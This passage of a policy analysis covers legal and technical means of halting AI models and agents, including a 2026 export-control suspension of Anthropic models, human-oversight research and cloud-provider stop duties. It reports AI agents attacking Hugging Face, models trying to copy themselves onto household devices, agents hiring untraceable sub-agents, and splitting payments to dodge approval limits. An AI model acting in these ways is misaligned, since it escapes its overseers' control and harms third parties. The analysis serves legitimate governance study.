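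Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone that night, Americans included.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the weakness narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, developers could release almost nothing, since nobody can yet make a model's safeguards perfect. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

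Officials gave a different account. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's reaction to the government's concerns. Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, later told lawmakers that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter.

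Mythos 5, the model with weaker safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", all approved by the government, to use it again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the letter.

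Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and computing power for official tests. The executive order had only requested early access, but after the shutdown companies had strong reasons to grant it.

### Emergency power without a dedicated statute

The government never published the letter, but Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds in it. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a licence because foreign military intelligence might otherwise obtain its product.

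Commerce has used such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security. Mondaq's analysis says the Anthropic letter was new both in treating an AI model as an item subject to export controls and in counting access to it as an export. The second step is harder to defend, because a customer abroad who sends Claude a question receives an answer while the model stays on its servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that this kind of access doesn't fit the regulations' definitions of "export" and "release".

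No court decided whether the essay was right, because Anthropic complied and then reached an agreement. A lawsuit would have been difficult anyway, because the 2018 Act exempts Commerce's decisions under it from the usual statute on judicial review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim.

Courts sometimes stop presidents who stretch old laws. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In February 2026 it ruled that an emergency-powers law did not let President Trump impose tariffs. The government would answer that Congress did authorise export controls, and that judges should hesitate to second-guess a decision about foreign intelligence. That argument is strongest when the danger really is foreign access.

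Export controls would not have helped in July, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI and could do harm without anyone abroad having access to them. The Commerce Department could perhaps have barred OpenAI's foreign staff from the models, but that would not have stopped the agents.

The AI Kill Switch Act would provide a more regular procedure. Homeland Security would have to find that a covered incident had occurred, consult two other parts of the government, choose a proportionate response and report to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the department reconsidered, and a request left unanswered for five days would be denied automatically. Still, if the act had been in force in June, Anthropic would have known what finding the government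 had to make and which court could review it.

Companies face government pressure even without a statute. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 in stages at the administration's request. Perez traces that request to voluntary agreements, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose two products overnight may not feel free to refuse.

### How many votes would override a veto?

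President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, shortly after the new Congress ends. Congress can override his veto only if two thirds of those voting in each house support the bill.

| | Democrats | Votes to override if everyone votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives | At least 259 | 290 of 435 | Up to 31 |
| Senate | 56 | 67 of 100 | 11 |

The seat counts come from Lau and colleagues and leave three House seats unassigned. If Democrats won all three, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, about one in six House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators would have to vote against their own president. The Senate is harder. A bill there needs four Republican senators to get past a filibuster and seven more to override a veto.

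In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects online platforms from lawsuits. Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Members of both parties wanted the rest of the bill, and a president must sign or veto a bill as a whole, so a limit on AI would have its best chance as part of a similar bill. The Senate's vote of 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws also shows that Republicans will defy the industry, though that vote didn't require them to override their president.

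Even if Congress overrode a veto, a power to halt models would have no effect if the president's officials never used it. A duty to halt models written into the law itself would be more reliable, because companies would have to obey it without waiting for an order. So would a liability rule, because victims could enforce it themselves.

### Pre-emption: a floor or a ceiling?

While Congress is deadlocked, states can keep legislating. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. Such pre-emption can set either a minimum standard, which states may exceed, or a maximum.

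Suppose Congress required a person to approve any purchase over $1,000 by an AI agent, and California required approval for every account an agent opened. If the federal rule were a floor, the manager's firm would have to follow both rules in California. If it were a ceiling, California's rule would be void, and the agent could open any number of small accounts there without approval.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act leaned towards a ceiling on transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties, though a state could apparently still have required a stop button. Representative Trahan's November outline would set a floor instead. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill that would also set a floor, and that he would reject a ceiling.

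Companies have a fair argument for a federal ceiling on training rules, which would stop states from setting stricter ones. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so if fifty states set different training rules, the strictest state could in effect decide for everyone. The argument is weaker for the use of agents, because a firm can change an agent's settings in one state far more easily than it can retrain the model. Congress could therefore set a ceiling for development and a floor for use, which states could exceed. People who favour a floor for both reply that Congress may take years to update a rule that turns out to be too weak.

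A statute's wording can also decide whether victims get compensation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocked a patient's state-law claims over a heart catheter approved by the Food and Drug Administration, because the medical device statute expressly displaced state requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over an approved drug's label because the prescription drug statute had no such clause. A federal law that broadly barred stricter state rules on AI could end state negligence claims, even if nobody mentioned them in the debate.

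The president can't pre-empt state law by himself. In December 2025 he signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), and Lieu's office replied that only Congress could create a framework that displaced state laws. Federal lawyers can still ask courts to strike down a state law, but they must base the claim on an existing federal statute or the Constitution.

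### Constitutional challenges in the United States

No American court has ruled on a general legal limit on what AI agents may do, so older cases have to serve as guides. Anyone challenging such a limit would probably raise free speech first. In the 1990s the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

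The government's best answer is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court upheld an order under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but held that the law restricted what the program did, not what it expressed. A rule that an agent may not open accounts without approval looks even safer from a free-speech challenge, because opening an account is an act. A ban on publishing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, would be much closer to Bernstein's case.

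In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over her son's suicide after his conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Reporting duties can also raise speech problems. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that California probably couldn't force social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and similar categories. A requirement to report that a model broke into a server is easier to defend, because the company would be stating a fact about its product rather than taking a side in a public controversy.

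A vague law can violate the right to due process, because people must be able to tell what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered any crime presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury". A company could make the same argument against a ban on AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, especially if violating the ban were a crime.

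The government would rely on *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which the Court tolerated more vagueness in business regulation, particularly when the penalties are civil and companies can ask officials what a rule means. The AI Kill Switch Act has only civil penalties, requires officials to write detailed rules, and forgives small violations that a company corrects within 30 days. Legislators could avoid most of the risk of a vagueness challenge by using a compute threshold, but the law would then regulate models by size instead of independence.

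Challenges based on interstate commerce mainly threaten state laws. Courts have long read the Constitution as preventing states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or placing excessive burdens on interstate trade. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked a New York law on indecent material online, partly because it controlled what people in other states could publish. A developer could argue that a California rule on training likewise governs its product everywhere.

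The states' best answer is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all of those pigs were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that large effects elsewhere make a state law almost automatically invalid. California's AI laws also apply to local and outside companies alike, and OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. Congress has far more freedom than the states. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court let it ban even marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, so it could probably regulate a model that a laboratory never sells.

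The fourth challenge concerns how much Congress may leave to officials. A statute must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court hasn't struck down a federal law for lacking one since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme against this objection. The more serious risk is that judges will find an agency has claimed a power Congress never gave it. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

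These rulings threaten powers improvised from older laws more than powers that a new law expressly grants. A bill that expressly lets officials limit how fast AI capabilities grow, or update a definition by rule, gives judges the authorisation they look for. The government could point to the statute's wording and the factors officials must consider. Commerce would have had a harder time in June, because it would have had to persuade a court that a 2018 export law covered questions typed into a model on a server that never moved.

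### Proportionality in the EU

EU legislation must be proportionate, which means that it must be suitable for achieving a legitimate aim and that no milder measure would work as well. The Court of Justice usually gives legislators wide discretion on complex economic questions, and in *Vodafone* (2010) it upheld caps on mobile roaming charges. It is stricter when a law seriously interferes with fundamental rights, and in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) it struck down a directive that made telephone companies store data on almost everyone's calls.

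A rule requiring a stop button on a recruitment agent would very probably survive a court challenge, because the button costs little and the agent can stay on the market. A ban on every agent that chooses its own intermediate goals would be harder to defend. Companies have a right under EU law to conduct a business and could argue that spending limits or human approval would prevent the same harm. The EU would need evidence that those milder measures don't work.

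## Would enacted limits work?

A law that survives every court challenge may still not change what machines do. Few rules on self-directed machines have been in force long enough to measure their effects, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from studies of what stopped harmful AI systems in the past and of how well people catch a machine's mistakes.

### What stopped harmful systems

Besides surveying the law, Perez studied 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately recorded what had stopped the system in each case, if anything, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez settled their disagreements under rules he had fixed beforehand. He dropped 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

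In 972 of these cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. In 340 of those, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, either the legal authority or the technology to stop it was missing. Perez found no case in which stopping the system would have been impossible even in principle.

Legal authority was missing in 506 of the 632 cases and technology in the other 126. American courts, for example, used the program COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. They could easily have stopped using it, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it, so Perez counts this as a legal gap. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras hadn't distinguished from the bright sky. Stopping the car in time would have required hazard detection that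 didn't yet exist.

The balance in these totals, which seems to favor giving officials more power to halt machines, reverses for "agentic" systems. Perez defines these as systems that pursue an objective over several steps with limited supervision. The table divides his 1,213 cases by type of system. Its figures for cases stopped and for unused stops are calculated from his percentages and totals.

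| Type of system | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

In the 30 agentic cases where technology was missing, an official's order would have achieved nothing because nobody could have carried it out. A law that lets officials order such machines halted therefore also needs to require that the machines be built with a way to stop them. Legislatures have mostly enacted the power without that requirement, and the EU has postponed its stop-button rule.

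In the largest group of agentic cases, 47 in all, a stop was available and nobody used it. New powers or technology would not have helped in those cases, because somebody still had to notice the problem and act. Noticing can be hard even for the company responsible. Hugging Face ended the July attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until days later. Before then, a regulator with full power to halt the agents would not have known which company to give the order to.

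The study's database contains only reported cases, so a stop that prevented harm may never appear in it, and the 80% figure probably overstates how often stopping fails. Perez also counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, although he writes in his coding notes that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible. Someone who gave that more weight would classify many of the 506 cases as technical rather than legal.

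The coding was uncertain too. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. He considers the classification by autonomy among the least reliable parts of the data.

A ratio of 30 to 5 could stay lopsided even with a fair amount of miscoding, but it is weak evidence about software. Of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents like the one that rented the servers.

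### Can people catch a machine's mistakes?

A rule requiring a human decision assumes that the person will notice when the machine is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and official documents that rely on this assumption. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green concluded that most research contradicts the assumption.

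In experiments that Green ran with Yiling Chen in 2019, people read a defendant's file, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and predicted what the defendant would do. An algorithm's advice can make such predictions more accurate, but people usually misjudge when to depart from it. Field studies have found people both deferring to algorithms too much and overriding them too often. London police officers checking a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and so detained more people.

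Green also reports an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff use a score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the score's errors. They probably did better because they knew things about the family that the score left out. A finance manager who sees only the agent's own summary of a purchase has no such additional information.

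*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested people overseeing a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants had the agent write six short programs. Two were correct, two had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and two had an error that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read, run and change the code. They still fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors with a recorded result. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the work was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

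Participants improved with feedback. After three tasks, the researchers showed them their results, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. But their vigilance seemed to fade quickly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. These numbers are small and come from a laboratory, and someone who could lose a job over a bad approval might be more careful. Still, the results suggest a simple way to improve human-decision rules. A regulator could make firms plant known errors among the requests and tell reviewers which ones they missed.

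Other ways of helping reviewers have drawbacks or limited effects. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on a machine's advice if they must reach their own decision before seeing it. But then the reviewer does the work twice, which removes much of the reason for having the machine. Explanations can even make people rely on a machine too much. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people checking an AI they knew was usually right, and found that it was difficult to give them meaningful help.

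A second AI could help with the checking, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a trial in which AI-written reviews led expert programmers to find more minor problems but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time.

Green would require government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to submit that justification for public approval. This would slow down useful systems as well as bad ones. If the same rule applied to companies, they would at least have to show how many errors a human reviewer catches, rather than just that the reviewer clicked "approve".

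### How many actions can one person check?

Suppose a law requires a person to approve every action of the computing-bill agent, and the agent takes 600 actions an hour. Even a good reviewer, working alone, would have only six seconds for each action. The table shows how the burden changes with the number of requests.

| Requests per hour | Seconds for each, with one reviewer | Reviewers needed at 30 seconds each | Reviewers needed at 5 minutes each |
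|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| 120 | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| 600 | 6 | 5 | 50 |
| 6,000 | 0.6 | 50 | 500 |

In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the hidden error and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the error. Checking a sign-up form is also quicker than checking code, but six seconds is hardly enough to read the form.

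A firm could have people approve each action of an agent on a long task, perhaps by hiring 50 reviewers, but it would then have little reason to use the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it calls such approval "impossible by construction". Many agents also work for much shorter stretches. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A rule requiring frequent approval would mainly affect the more independent systems.

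A narrower rule might require approval only for new accounts and large payments. If that covered 12 of the 600 actions, one reviewer would have five minutes for each. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends fixing some of these checkpoints in advance and letting the agent ask for help when it is uncertain. Fixed checkpoints are easier to enforce because they don't depend on the agent recognising a risk. They also have gaps, since an agent that must ask before spending more than $1,000 could make five payments of $900 without asking.

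Legislators might instead require people to review a fixed share of decisions, but the same share would be too high for some products or too low for others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems with almost the same accuracy that needed different amounts of review to become equally reliable. People had to check 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 600 decisions an hour, that would be about 235 reviews for the first system and 178 for the second.

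Nobody could read every message a large group of agents sends. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the July test exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At ten seconds a message, one person would have needed 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them, but the attack lasted three days. Software would have to pick out the suspicious messages, so the human check would depend on another machine.

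### Published models and duties on computing providers

A stop order works best when one company controls the system. If a developer has published a model's trained parameters, people can run copies on their own computers, and the developer can't switch those off. The finance manager's firm could run its agent on such a copy and keep running it after the EU ordered the developer to recall the model. Kyrychenko and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. Removing that exemption would not retrieve the copies people already have.

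Regulators can order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. The Commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied, because an outsider can't easily confirm that a model is gone. A sworn statement may be enough for one known company, but not for thousands of anonymous people who have downloaded a model.

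Perez therefore wants emergency powers over the companies whose equipment and services agents use. An agent can be interrupted at the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips or the power supply. No law in his survey covers the servers, chips or power supply. Under his proposal, a government agency could order cloud companies and model hosts to interrupt a specified activity to prevent serious and imminent harm. The agency would give reasons for each order and set conditions for restarting the activity. Orders would expire after a short time unless renewed, and affected companies could ask for a prompt review.

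A cloud company could shut down the three rented accounts even if nobody at the manager's firm knew they existed. But it would have to work out which customer's activity the stop order covered, which might require monitoring all customers more closely, and a mistake could cut off a hospital. Criminals might also send false stop orders, so cloud companies would have to verify each one. Duties on cloud companies would not cover a model running on privately owned hardware, and in Anthropic's October experiments models tried to spread across household devices.

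Some engineers propose chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their permission to run. Such chips could limit privately owned hardware too, but older chips would be unaffected, and whoever controlled the renewals would have great power over lawful users. A ban on publishing the most dangerous models would apply at an earlier stage, but it would harm researchers and small firms that rely on free models, and it would not remove models already in circulation.

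### Machines run from another country

A company can also run an agent from a country without such limits and sell the agent's services over the internet. Market access conditions like the EU's give large foreign developers a strong reason to comply, but they have little effect on fraudsters or on laboratories with no European customers.

Governments can also act through companies at home. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the internet regulator can have other bodies take technical measures against foreign services. Perez points to a 2014 precedent in which the EU's Court of Justice held that Google could be required to remove links from searches for a person's name, even though the linked newspaper page stayed online. A similar rule could make cloud and payment companies refuse to serve a foreign agent. These companies would then have to decide which agents to exclude, and they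 would probably turn away some harmless ones to be safe.

Courts disagree about how far such orders should reach. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld a worldwide order to remove search results, while two years later the EU's court declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. A worldwide order to stop an agent would be more effective than a national one, but if every country could issue one, the most restrictive government could decide what everyone else may use.

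Countries and companies can cooperate without being ordered to. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, security firms and internet registries in many countries worked together to contain it. One participant later said that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Voluntary cooperation depends on nearly everyone wanting the same result, which is more likely with a criminal worm than with a profitable agent.

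### Agents with no clear owner

Suppose the computing-bill agent hires a negotiating agent from another company, which hires a third agent to open the accounts, and the third agent uses a stolen identity. Reed and colleagues warn that agents may recruit untrustworthy assistants in this way. The manager's firm may never learn that the third agent exists, and that agent's maker may be impossible to find.

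The EU AI Act can shift the duty to correct a high-risk system from its original maker to a company less able to stop it. A company that puts its own name on such a system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the legal provider. The original maker then no longer has the provider's duties for that system, even if it still runs the underlying model.

Blycha and colleagues would respond with their proposed registry of agents and owners. Software would check each registered agent's actions against legal rules as the agent worked, and withdrawing the agent's authority would act as a "legal kill switch". They also want organisations to admit only registered agents. A cloud company could then refuse the third agent an account without knowing who owned the agent.

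Registration works only if enough businesses refuse unregistered agents, and a business risks losing a customer each time it refuses one. Checking would take small firms time and money, and the registry could become a detailed record of what people's agents do. An agent that passed for a human customer would avoid the check. Registration might keep a self-copying agent from trading openly, but it wouldn't delete the copies.

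Strict liability would make the firm that started the chain pay without proof of fault, which would give the manager a good reason to forbid the agent to hire others. But the firm might also have to pay for a fraud it could not have discovered. Blycha and colleagues warn that this exposure could discourage firms from using agents at all unless they can manage and insure against it. Some discouragement may be desirable if the agents are dangerous, but it would also affect careful users.

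Courts sometimes issue orders against people nobody has identified. In 2011 the English High Court forbade unknown defendants from spreading intimate images taken from a woman's missing phone. American courts have issued emergency orders against the unknown operators of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Investigators still have to find equipment they can use to disrupt the network. For agents, that equipment would often belong to a cloud company, so duties on computing providers may help even where registration and liability fail.

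### Limits that held

Of the 241 stops in Perez's data, 76 came from private organisations such as the developer, 58 from government agencies, 41 from courts, 34 from platforms or cloud providers, and only 32 from automatic cut-outs. Agentic systems were the most likely to stop, at 32% of cases against 18% for non-agentic ones. Perez can't say why, but one likely reason is that many of the agentic systems were vehicles and robots, which people can see and whose operators are usually known.

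In 2021, California suspended the driverless-testing permit of Pony.ai, a self-driving car company. The company needed the permit to test cars without drivers, and continuing without it would have been easy to notice, so the state didn't have to understand the software or send a command to the cars. The same was true of Cruise two years later. The 737 MAX grounding held for similar reasons, since a passenger jet in flight is hard to hide.

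A ban on use can work when the operator is known. In 2022 a Brazilian court ordered São Paulo's state-owned metro company to halt its facial recognition system. The Federal Trade Commission barred the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years from 2024. Customers or staff might have noticed a breach, though the Commission relied on sworn statements that the company had deleted its models. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, before the ban could be fully tested.

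Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the night it received the Commerce Department's letter because customers used the models through services it could switch off. It also had a large business to lose if it disobeyed. If Anthropic had published the models' parameters three days earlier, it could have obeyed the letter just as quickly, but people around the world could have kept running their copies.
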